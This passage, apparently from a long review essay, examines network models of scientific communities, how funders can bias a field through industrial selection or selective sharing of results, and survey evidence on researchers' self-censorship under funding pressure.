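Zollman compared three kinds of network. In a cycle, each scientist hears from two neighbours. A wheel adds one scientist who is connected to all the others. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The complete network reached agreement fastest and was the most likely to agree on the worse treatment, while the cycle was slowest and most reliable. Zollman also simulated every possible network of six people and found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

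The slower networks preserve what he called transient diversity, in which a community keeps testing rival options before it settles on one. The diversity has to end eventually, or the community never uses what it has learned.

### How often does sharing do harm?

Zollman had given his scientists an extremely hard problem. B worked 50.1 per cent of the time, and each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round. We would expect 501 successes from B and 500 from A, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so a single batch gives almost no evidence about which is better.

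Rosenstock and her colleagues reran the simulations with easier problems. With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each, the cycle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points once B worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. At that rate, B averaged 25 more successes than A per 1,000 trials, which is more than the usual chance variation, so scientists rarely reached the wrong conclusion in any network.

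The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the cycle found it in every run. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few fields would accept that delay to avoid an error that occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of runs.

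Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stays the same whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse in this model, so he may be right, but over much of the range they tried, the difference was too small to detect. In their preprint, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), they called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published article, they say only that their results should lower confidence in the effect to some degree.

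The milder wording seems right for small fields, because the effect persists when there are few researchers, each study is small and the rival theories are close in merit. All three conditions are common in a specialty of a few dozen people. However, nobody knows how to place a real field on the model's scale. Even after counting the researchers, we cannot tell whether two research programmes differ by 0.1 or 10 per cent in their chance of success.

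Hiding some of the data is also an odd response to a shortage of it. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or make sure someone keeps working on the less popular option. Either approach would let everyone see all the results.

### Other ways to keep options open

Stubbornness can also keep scientists from abandoning an option too early. A doctor who starts at Beta(60, 40) also expects B to work 60 per cent of the time, but three successes in ten trials lower her estimate only to 0.57, at Beta(63, 47), so she keeps using B. In Zollman's simulations, very strong initial beliefs made the complete network the most reliable of the three networks, because nobody gave up early and everyone eventually saw a lot of data. But communities that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

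Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld then modeled scientists who usually chose the option with the better record but occasionally tried the other. When the scientists did this often enough, complete networks did better than cycles. Sharing results is less dangerous in such a community because no run of bad luck can stop people from testing an option altogether.

Experimenting helps everybody else but puts the person who does it at a disadvantage. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of the field, describes exploration as a public good, which individuals acting alone may supply too little of. A junior researcher who spends three years on an unpromising theory may help her colleagues by ruling it out, but she will probably have trouble finding a job.

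The philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor (2023) reviewed proposals for maintaining diversity and concluded that paying for exploration is better than restricting communication. A funder could put most of its money into the approaches that look best and set aside smaller amounts for the others. They suggest long-term grants for laboratories that work on unpopular theories, which often cannot retool quickly, and extra compensation for researchers who take the risk. The case for paying for exploration is weaker where exploring does harm, as when patients receive a treatment that most doctors think is inferior.

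Wu and O'Connor do see a use for temporary isolation. Before the Event Horizon Telescope team released its picture of a black hole, four groups each made an image from the data without consulting the others. Because they had worked separately, their agreement was much better evidence that the image was right.

In models, mild confirmation bias and moderate distrust between groups can both make a community more accurate by slowing it down. Stronger bias or distrust splits the community into camps that never agree. No one would want to encourage either, and the right level would be hard to set.

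Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on accuracy: network density, community size, the strength of people's initial beliefs, how they adapt their learning, and whether a few weak ties link separate groups. Reducing connections was only one of several ways to avoid settling on a theory too early, and greater accuracy often required a lot of resources. In a field with one main funder, each grant for an unlikely theory leaves one fewer grant for a likely theory.

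### Experiments with people

Most experiments use a different kind of problem, which modellers call a landscape search. Each possible solution is a point on a map, and better solutions are higher. On a smooth map, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top. On a rugged map, people get stuck on small hills, and if a group copies its early leader, everyone may end up on the same small hill.

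The results conflict. David Lazer and Allan Friedman found in simulations that poorly connected groups did better on complex landscapes. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that when Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this with human participants, the better-connected groups did better, even on complex landscapes. The participants copied one another only partly and inaccurately, which seems to have preserved enough variety. Zollman's review lists the same experiment among those consistent with a benefit from limiting information, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper's account.

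Other experiments fit the models better. An earlier one by Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone suggested that less connected groups did better at harder searches. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer found that groups whose members communicated intermittently could outperform groups in constant contact. Together, the experiments support continuing to pursue several approaches to hard problems, but they do not favour any particular network structure.

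The evidence is firmer that well-connected people have too much influence on a group's opinion. In the simplest model, each person repeatedly replaces her estimate with the average of her own and her neighbours'. If nine people are each connected only to a tenth person at the centre, all ten end up with the same estimate, which is a weighted average of their first guesses. The central person's guess has a weight of 10/28, or about 36 per cent, and each of the others has about 7 per cent. Zollman reports two experiments in which group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected members.

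This would matter in a field like the ones Crane described, where a small productive core has most of the ties. Such a core need not be bad for the field. In these models, a group does best when the most reliable people have the most connections, so the core's effect depends on whether it earned its position by being right.

People can also go wrong because they see one another's verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Suppose a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, then announces which colour she thinks is more common. You draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to offset your own draw, and the later announcements make red slightly more likely. So you also say "red", as does everyone after you, and nobody ever learns about your blue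 marbles.

Groups in laboratory experiments largely behave this way, although some people trust their own marbles, which helps those who come later. A reviewer who marks a scientist down for having few papers in leading journals, as one of Ruth Itzhaki's reviewers did, is similarly relying on other people's judgements. It would help if people shared their evidence and not just their conclusions.

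Researchers have also begun to run such tests on teams of AI agents. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) examines how a team's search for formulas that fit data depends on which ideas its members can see. It does not aim to show that one communication structure is best for every task.

### When people hold rival theories

The scientists in Zollman's model choose between treatments and can count recoveries. Real scientists often disagree about both a theory and what it predicts. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) presents a model in which each agent considers two rival theories. The agent estimates what will happen if each theory is true and, separately, has a degree of support for one theory over the other.

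Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute about burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something and should get lighter, while the oxygen theory holds that it takes something in and should get heavier. Eight agents measured only the gas that a burning substance absorbed, for which both theories initially made the same prediction. Eight others measured the change in mass, which supported the oxygen theory.

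When the agents told one another only what each theory predicted, the groups came to favour different theories. The gas group settled on phlogiston, although it was in contact with agents who had decisive evidence against that theory. When agents also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

Sharing support for a theory helped in this case, whereas sharing results did harm in Zollman's, because people were mistaken for different reasons. Zollman's doctors gave up because they had all seen the same misleading results, while the gas group was wrong because it had not seen the important results, and another group's confidence was a good substitute for them. If the mass group had been confident and wrong, it would presumably have misled the gas group just as effectively. The simulation shows what is possible in a very simplified version of the history and is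 not evidence about how chemists actually changed their minds.

### Do stomach ulcers fit the model?

Zollman's main real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. From the late nineteenth century, doctors investigated two possible causes, acid and bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980, after Warren saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a patient's stomach. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

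Palmer had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. Zollman argues that Palmer's colleagues were reasonable to accept his study, which was large and careful, but that its influence delayed the field by about 30 years. If fewer people had read it, or more of them had been stubborn, someone might have kept looking for the bacterium.

John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently successfully. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. His case suggests that keeping a dissenter at work is not enough if nobody will listen to his results.

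Historians and philosophers disagree about whether the case fits. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, summarise the usual account, in which neither theory had decisively won or been severely refuted before 1954. That account supports Zollman's premise that the field had a real diversity of theories to lose. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, reopened the question of whether Palmer's study was the main reason researchers abandoned the bacterial theory. If researchers were already losing interest for other reasons, limiting the circulation of one paper would have changed little.

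Even on the usual account, the case also differs from the model in the source of the error. In the model, scientists go wrong because of bad luck in small samples, and more trials would correct them. Palmer's sample was large, and his error came from his method, so ten more groups using the same stain would have made the same mistake. Isolation might still have helped, because a doctor who had never heard of Palmer could have tried antibiotics, whose success does not depend on a stain. But the more direct remedy was to examine the stomach in a different way.

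Rosenstock and colleagues think Zollman's models are best used as "how-potentially" stories, which identify something that might happen in real communities and is worth looking for. The models show that more communication need not always help a group of rational people. We cannot conclude from them that a particular field went wrong because its members communicated too much, because that would require knowing what they read, what they would otherwise have tested, and what they would have found.

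### How a funder can select a field's conclusions

Funding can reduce a field's diversity as much as a famous paper can. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how a company can bias a field without influencing what any scientist believes. The company funds researchers whose methods already produce results it likes. Those researchers then do more research, become more prominent and train more students, who use the same methods.

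Their example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought that suppressing irregular beats would prevent fatal heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed the idea but was cautious about it. He warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped. They could measure this in days or weeks, whereas measuring survival took years and cost far more.

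The drug manufacturers funded researchers who measured heartbeats. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Measuring heartbeats gradually became normal, even among researchers without industry money.

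In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people or more. Yet Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he received industry funding, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the 1989 trial.

A simple example shows how selection works. Suppose a field has 20 researchers who each run 75 trials a year. Without treatment, half of all patients do well. With the drug, only 45 per cent do, and 15 of the researchers use a method that correctly shows this. The other five honestly use a method that puts the figure at 55 per cent. A company now pays for 100 extra trials a year by each of those five. When researchers retire, their replacements learn a method from someone in the field, and the more trials a researcher runs, the more likely she is to be the teacher. If everyone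 retires at once, we would expect the following:

| Stage | Researchers using the favourable method | Their share of trials | Average success rate reported for the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the funding | 25% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Funding begins | 25% | 44% | 49.4% |
| Next generation | 44% | 64% | 51.4% |
| Generation after that | 64% | 81% | 53.1% |

By the next generation, the published evidence indicates that the drug is better than nothing, even though nobody has changed a result or adopted a view for money.

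In practice researchers retire one at a time, so chance also affects the outcome. In this field, the favourable method eventually becomes the only one in use in 25 per cent of cases without the company's money, and in about 98 per cent with it.

In Holman and Bruner's simulations, researchers differ in productivity, use slightly different methods, share data and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Even modest funding from a company made the community noticeably less likely to choose the better option. When everyone used the same method, the company could not select researchers by method, and its money had no effect.

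Holman and Bruner's model complicates the case for diversity. Zollman's communities benefit when people test different options, as long as everyone measures success in the same way. When researchers measure success differently, as in Holman and Bruner's model, communities are less reliable even without industry funding, because some researchers have methods that would always favour the worse option.

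Public money can make the bias worse. Suppose a public agency in the example can pay for 250 more trials a year. If it funds the most productive researchers, all the money goes to the five whom the company already funds, and their share of all trials rises from 44 to 50 per cent. If the agency ignores work that the company paid for, all 20 researchers look equally productive. If it then divides the money evenly among them, the five will run about 42 per cent of trials. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulations. However, ignoring industry-funded work would be unpopular with the people who did it, and difficult where public and private money support the same project.

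It is hard to say how much selection contributed to the heart-drug disaster. Counting irregular heartbeats was quick and cheap, so the method might have spread without the companies' help. The model also assumes that researchers never abandon a method, but Winkle began much more rigorous studies when he saw danger. The bias lasted only until researchers ran the decisive test, a trial that counted deaths, and the drugs' reputation collapsed.

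A charity that sincerely believes in one approach and funds only the people who use it will shift a field through selection, just as a company with a financial motive would. If the approach is right, the field will reach the truth sooner. But the funding makes the approach more popular whether or not it is right, so the growing popularity of a well-funded method is not much evidence that it works.

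### True results, selectively shared

A funder can also mislead people outside the field without influencing the scientists. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that promoted independent studies favourable to smoking. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The industry also paid for its own research and published the results that suited it.

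Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, added two kinds of agent to Zollman's model. Policy makers listen to some of the scientists but do no research. A propagandist sees all the studies, which are genuine, and passes on only those that happen to favour the worse option.

Suppose B works 55 per cent of the time and A works half the time. Twenty scientists each test B on ten patients. By chance, about five of the 20 studies will have fewer than five successes, and together these five will contain about 16 more failures than successes. The propagandist shows these five to a policy maker, who also follows ten of the scientists and sees, on average, 55 successes and 45 failures from them. The propagandist's 16 extra failures outweigh the scientists' ten extra successes, so the policy maker's confidence in B falls, even as the scientists grow more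 certain of it. If she followed all 20 scientists, she would see 20 extra successes, enough to outweigh the 16 extra failures, and would slowly learn the truth.

Larger studies are a good defence against the propagandist. With 100 patients in each study, he would have a surplus of only about 16 failures to show her, while ten scientists would give her a surplus of 100 successes. A propagandist who runs his own research has an incentive to run many small studies. If he can afford 1,000 patients, one big study will almost certainly favour B. But if he runs 1,000 studies of one patient each and publishes only the failures, he will have about 450 results against B and none in its favour.

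This example counts some studies twice, because the policy maker may hear about the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this in their main simulations, arguing that repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the general results held.

A slow debate can therefore help scientists by giving them time to test the alternatives, but it can also hurt the public if the propagandist is winning, because he gets more rounds to collect misleading studies. Journalists can cause a milder version of this problem by accident. In another simulation, policy makers took longer to accept the better option when a journalist reported one study from each side in every round.

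The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model never take into account who is sending them the studies, but someone who knows that a tobacco company chose the evidence should discount it. The model therefore applies best when the selection is hard to see, for example when a funder's newsletter describes only its grantees' promising results.

### Expert panels or a lottery?

Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, used a landscape model to test whether a central funder should choose projects by peer review or by methods that leave some of the choice to chance. The results depended on the size of the landscape, and on large ones the methods that included chance did significantly better than peer review.

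One likely reason is that reviewers are best at judging work that resembles what they already know. Suppose a funder can support ten projects a year, each on a different topic, from 100 possible topics. Its reviewers understand 20 of these well and always choose the best ten of them. If the most important discovery lies among the other 80 topics, they will never fund it. A lottery over all 100 topics would have a 65 per cent chance of funding it at least once in ten years. If reviewers chose eight topics and a lottery chose the other two from the 80 unfamiliar ones, the chance would be 22 per cent, but the funder would lose much less of the benefit of the reviewers' knowledge than with a full lottery.

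A lottery offers less benefit when the landscape is smaller. If there were only 25 topics, reviewers who knew 20 of them would miss very little. The drawbacks of a lottery are also greater when reviewers judge proposals well, and evidence from the NIH suggests that only some panels do. Wu and O'Connor think lotteries make most sense where experts disagree about which approaches are promising and where it is worth waiting for an accurate answer. They suggest weighting the draw so that proposals the reviewers like have a better chance.

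A lottery would also limit the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner describe, because the funder could not pick only the people whose methods it liked. But a lottery can draw only from the proposals the funder receives. If researchers with unpopular ideas have left the field, or don't apply because they expect to be rejected, a lottery among the remaining applicants will still mostly fund popular ideas.

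## How often do scientists hold back their views, and does funding explain it?

Many scientists say they hold back, but there is little evidence on whether they do so because they depend on a funder. Depending on the question, between about a sixth and a half of respondents report changing, softening or withholding something. When a dominant funder changes what it will accept, researchers clearly reword their grant applications, and some also drop topics. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, measured dependence directly and found that economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money wrote somewhat less about politically sensitive topics after the US government began to discourage those topics. The effect was unclear, however, when the comparison was based on each author's own university.

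### Four kinds of holding back

Surveys often combine four different things. Suppose a charity that runs its own meals programme pays a researcher to study school meals.

- She avoids a topic if she never tests whether the charity's programme works.
- She softens a conclusion if she tests it, finds no benefit and calls the results "promising".
- She stays silent in public if she publishes the result but turns down every interview about it.
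- The funder stops her if the charity tells her not to publish.

The first three can be self-censorship, where a scientist withholds or softens a view or result for fear of consequences, without being ordered to. The fourth is suppression by a funder. Avoided topics leave gaps in the literature, while softened conclusions make it misleading.

Researchers may avoid a topic for reasons other than self-censorship. Outsiders who stay out of an eminent scientist's subfield may expect to be outcompeted. Kempner (2008) points out in *The Chilling Effect* that all researchers also adapt their plans to what funders want, so she counted only silences that researchers themselves blamed on a particular political controversy.

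### The scientists on a congressional list

That controversy began in July 2003, when Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The amendment failed by two votes. A few months later, a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most for work on sex, drugs and HIV. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost any money.

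Kempner surveyed all 162 researchers involved in the controversy, and 82 (51 per cent) replied. Half of them had since removed words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." About a quarter had gone further. Seven per cent had reframed studies, and 17 per cent had dropped them or not renewed them. Four people changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy, and one of them gave up academic research.

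All the researchers Kempner studied had held NIH grants, so she could not compare them with people who depended less on the NIH. But their answers suggest why dependence might matter. A quarter said the affair had made them more likely to look for money elsewhere, yet 74 of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, they said that only federal grants could pay for projects as large as theirs. This fits the idea that a funder has more influence when it is hard to replace, but it rests on the researchers' own accounts, given two or three years later.

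NIH project officers often recommended the rewording, so it is also unclear how much of it was the researchers' idea. A few researchers said the officers' suggestions would have amounted to a different project.

Pressure can also come from people who control no money. Kempner and two colleagues described such "informal constraints" in *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005). For example, animal rights activists had persuaded some scientists to stop using certain animals in research.

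### Pressure from the funder

Martinson, Anderson and de Vries (2005) surveyed early- and mid-career scientists with NIH grants for *Scientists behaving badly*. In the survey, 15.5 per cent said they had changed "the design, methodology or results of a study" under pressure from a funding source in the previous three years. According to the news report *Study Charts Science's Ethical Swamplands*, the questionnaire went to almost 8,000 people and 3,247 replied, a response rate of about 41 per cent.

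The survey question combines changing a study's design with changing its results. A letter in ASM News' *Scientists Behaving Badly* objected that the two are very different. A funder that insists on a larger control group is probably improving the study. Only 0.3 per cent of respondents admitted to falsifying data, so most of the 15.5 per cent had probably changed the design, although someone who had played down an awkward finding might not call that falsification. The question also treats all funding sources alike, whether they paid for one experiment or the whole laboratory.

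McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked more precise questions. They contacted researchers from 208 published trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking and substance use, and 104 replied. Seven questions were about the funder's actions, such as delaying publication until after an election or trying to discredit the team. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one such action. Nine said the funder had been reluctant to publish unfavourable results, six that it had asked them to alter their conclusions, and three that it had asked them to leave out unfavourable findings.

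These answers show what funders tried, but not whether the researchers gave in. Since all the trials had been published, the sample also excludes any whose publication a funder had blocked.

McCrabb and colleagues recorded the type of funder, but not how much the researcher depended on it. Suppression was most common, at 28 per cent, when the funder was a government agency whose main job was not research, compared with 19 per cent for dedicated research agencies. This difference makes sense, because an agency that runs health programmes has a stake in whether they work, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

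Nobody with industry or philanthropic funding reported any suppression, but this is also weak evidence. For example, if ten of the trials had been funded by philanthropy and the true rate were 26 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no reports among them.

McCrabb and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists that found a sharper contrast between employers. Suppression affected 34 per cent of those working for government and 30 per cent of those in industry, but only 5 per cent of those at universities. The suppression mainly concerned internal communication and the media. Government scientists depend on their employer for their whole salary, but they also work under rules about speaking to journalists that university scientists usually don't have.

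### Fear of colleagues

Researchers may have more reason to fear their colleagues than their funders. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey conducted in late 2021. Of the 4,603 professors invited from 133 universities, 470 (10 per cent) answered at least some questions. The survey listed ten controversial claims, mostly about sex, race and gender. For each, professors rated how likely it was to be true, then answered, "how reluctant would you feel about sharing your beliefs on this topic openly?"

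The professors' average reluctance to speak openly ranged from 26 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the claim. They thought the biggest risks were attacks on social media (64) and ostracism by peers (55), while losing their jobs scored only 18. Damage to their careers scored 45, but that item combined grants with publishing, promotion, awards and invitations to give talks. Clark and colleagues did not measure funding dependence, so we cannot tell how much of the worry was about money.

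The comparison by tenure is the closest this survey comes to testing whether dependence makes professors hold back. Professors who probably had tenure were about as reluctant to express their views as those without it, at 40.0 against 40.6. Job security therefore does not seem to make professors much more outspoken, unless outspoken people are less likely to get tenure. But tenure protects a professor's salary and not the grants that pay a laboratory's staff, so the result does not rule out an effect of funding.

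For nine of the ten claims, people who believed the claim were more reluctant to discuss it. Anyone who judged the profession's opinion from conference talks would therefore underestimate support for those claims.

For *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, surveyed 6,269 faculty at 55 colleges. About 35 per cent had toned down their written work to avoid controversy, compared with 9 per cent of social scientists in the 1950s, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. The rise may be real, but FIRE's sample was not limited to social scientists. FIRE also asked how often faculty had kept an opinion to themselves because of how other faculty, students or the administration would respond, but this question did not include funders.

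More recently, American political scientists who censored themselves most often cited worries about harassment (64 per cent), followed by professional consequences such as losing a job or promotion (48 per cent), Rowsell reports in Times Higher Education.

Punishment seems much rarer than fear of it. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 4 to 11 per cent of faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. Faculty may exaggerate the danger, or few may get into trouble because so many keep quiet.

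### When a dominant funder changes its mind

The federal government is the largest funder of academic research in the United States, and in 2025 it abruptly changed what it would support. Executive orders in January targeted diversity programmes, and by February agencies were reportedly screening grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants that year.

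Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 5,461 continuing NIH awards whose summaries had contained at least one of 235 sensitive terms. Within a year, 39.7 per cent of the summaries had lost all such terms, compared with 0.08 per cent the year before. However, the NIH had told its staff to ask for the removal of "DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) from many awards, so the funder ordered some of these edits. Xie and colleagues could not see who had made each one. University grant offices also screen proposals for risky words, as *GrantCheck* describes.

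A project's summary can change without the research changing. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a racial or ethnic population, and found revised aims concerning that population in 49. But some projects still had trials listed as active, so the work may have continued as before. R&D World reports that officials deny the NIH issued a list of banned words, and that government staff have asked for substantive changes to studies already under way.

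SciOPS, a survey panel at Arizona State University, asked scientists what they themselves had done, and 55 per cent said they had edited keywords in research proposals. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reproduces an article by two of the researchers, which reports that the 280 respondents came from 131 universities. Almost half had reframed a research topic, more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic, and 43 per cent had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public.

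The article describes the first group as having "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, which would include someone who checked a proposal and changed nothing. The survey asked about actions people took because they feared consequences for their work or career, which is broader than losing a grant. It is also unclear what "reframing" involves. In an example from Government Executive (2026), a researcher could present a study on weather and soybean disease as being about the disease instead of the climate. The experiment might stay the same, or it might lose the part about climate.

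For the largest of the recent surveys, *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026) emailed 225,663 academics in autumn 2025 and analysed 4,003 responses. The response rate was 2.98 per cent. One in five respondents had "avoided pursuing certain topics" in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy. In the 21 states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender, the figure was 29 per cent. The question did not cover federal grants, but 8 per cent of respondents had lost one in 2025, at least temporarily.

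Avoiding topics was not closely related to losing funding. Natural scientists were among the most likely to report that federal policy had reduced their funds (55 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in education), but the odds of avoiding a topic were more than twice as high in education. The sensitivity of a field's subject matter may explain more of this avoidance than its finances do. However, these figures don't directly test the effect of funding, because the question about avoiding topics did not mention funding.

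Evidence that scientists stay silent in public comes mostly from their own accounts. In IDDP's *Trump's 'fear factor'*, a prominent health researcher describes scientists' reluctance to seek publicity, and asks for anonymity in case the government targets the researcher's own funding. In a survey described by The Wildlife Society, nearly half of the ecological scientists mentioned being silenced, without being prompted. Both fit the idea that dependence on federal funding causes silence, but neither compares scientists who depend on it with those who don't.

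### A comparison by dependence

Rohner and colleagues made that comparison using 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026, which show changes in content sooner than journal articles do. They called a university "High-Fed" if the federal share of its research spending was above the median, and "Low-Fed" otherwise. They then used a language model to check whether each abstract used a word from the government's reported list in the context of gender, race or the environment. The context matters because "equity" in economics often means shares in a company.

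In simplified form, the effect they estimated is

(High-Fed after − High-Fed before) − (Low-Fed after − Low-Fed before)

where each term is the percentage of papers with such content, and "after" means from 2025 onwards. Any change that affected both groups equally cancels out.

The share of papers with such content fell by 2.7 percentage points at High-Fed universities relative to Low-Fed ones. This is a fall of roughly a quarter, since only about 11 per cent of all the papers had such content. A comparison with British papers gave a similar result, while Low-Fed American papers did not change relative to British ones. The share of a university's research money that came from the government also predicted the decline, but the total number of federal dollars did not. We would expect this if dependence on government money is what matters.

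Economists receive little federal money, and the result held when the team excluded papers that acknowledged such funding. Rohner and colleagues take this as a sign of self-censorship rather than a direct effect of lost grants. That seems reasonable, but the pressure may have come from university administrators worried about their medical schools. The team adjusted for universities' public changes to diversity policy but could not observe private advice to staff.

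The result is less convincing for individuals. When the team followed the same authors over time and classified them by their own university, the fall was only 1.2 points and could easily be chance. When they classified each paper by where most of its authors worked, the fall was again 2.7 points. But researchers choose their coauthors, so the second figure is weaker evidence that dependence changed anyone's behaviour.

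About half the decline came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists changed topic and not just vocabulary, but that split is statistically uncertain. High-Fed authors used fewer of the listed environmental words but seem to have kept writing about the environment. The study did not measure whether anyone softened a conclusion.

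### Who is missing from the answers

Surveys rarely reach people who have left research. Kempner asked only scientists who had already won NIH grants, and McCrabb and colleagues asked only researchers who had published their trials. For *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, Shalev, Nowels and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,904 early-career scientists with NIH awards and found that 18 per cent were much less likely to continue in research than a year earlier. If those scientists leave, later surveys will probably miss them.

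Fear may also keep people from answering. Three scientists refused to take part in Kempner's study because they thought a court might subpoena the data. FIRE's *College faculty are more likely to self-censor now* (2024) says that some professors did not feel safe even with anonymity, and Carter (2018), in *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists*, discusses an unusually low response to a survey of more than 63,000 government staff. On the other hand, angry people may be especially keen to reply. McCrabb and colleagues calculated how far non-response could have distorted their result, and the same arithmetic works for other surveys:

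| Behaviour | Among respondents | If no non-respondent experienced it | If every non-respondent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed words from applications (Kempner) | 51% | 26% | 75% |
| Changed a study under funder pressure (Martinson and colleagues) | 15.5% | about 6% | about 65% |
| Experienced suppression by a funder (McCrabb and colleagues) | 18% | 9% | 59% |
| Avoided a topic because of state policy (Ruediger and colleagues) | 20% | under 1% | 98% |

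The true figures are surely far from the extremes, but 4,003 replies do not make up for a 3 per cent response rate.

Even with perfect response rates, a simple comparison of dependent and independent researchers could mislead, because people with unpopular views may end up with different funders. Suppose 100 researchers depend on one foundation and 100 do not. The foundation seldom funds its critics, so only 20 of the dependent researchers disagree with it, compared with 40 of the independent ones. Among those who disagree, 70 per cent of the dependent researchers keep quiet about something important, compared with 50 per cent of the independent ones. Among those who agree, the figure is 10 per cent in both groups. Overall, 22 per cent of the dependent group and 26 per cent of the independent group keep quiet, so dependence would look harmless even though it makes critics more likely to stay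 silent.

### How strong is the link, and how could we test it?

Dependence plausibly makes scientists hold back, but the evidence is thin. Rohner and colleagues provide moderate evidence that dependence affects which words and topics appear in papers. For softened conclusions and public silence, there is almost no evidence beyond testimony and surveys that did not measure dependence.

A better test would start by recording what share of each researcher's income comes from one funder and how long the researcher could carry on without it. Researchers look for other money when a funder becomes unreliable, so measuring their dependence afterwards would partly capture their response. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reports that many American scientists are now seeking money from foundations and companies.

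An independent organisation would then ask the researchers privately, on a scale from 0 to 100, how promising they think the funder's favourite approach is. Later, people who do not know who funded whom would score the researchers' papers and talks on the same scale. The outcome is

gap = public score − private score

so a researcher who privately gives the approach 40 but writes as though it deserved 60 has a gap of 20.

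Next, the funder would randomly choose half of its grantees and guarantee them three more years of funding, whatever they said or published. If fear of losing funding causes the gap, the gap should shrink in the guaranteed group. If it stays at 20 in both groups, colleagues' disapproval becomes a more likely explanation. However, three years may be too short to reassure someone who will need the same funder afterwards. The researchers would also need to follow anyone who left the field.

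This could work even in a fairly small field. With 40 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in how much the gap changes, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 11 points, but not one of 5.

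## What happened when foundations paid for new fields?

The fields grew, and private money probably helped, but the foundations were backing ideas that already had supporters. From the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation steered biology towards physics and chemistry, and from the 1970s the Olin Foundation helped American law schools take up economics. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported outstanding life scientists rather than a new field, and they produced far more highly cited papers than similar scientists who relied on funding from the National Institutes of Health. There is very little evidence on what happened to researchers who disagreed with these funders.

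### How Warren Weaver chose people

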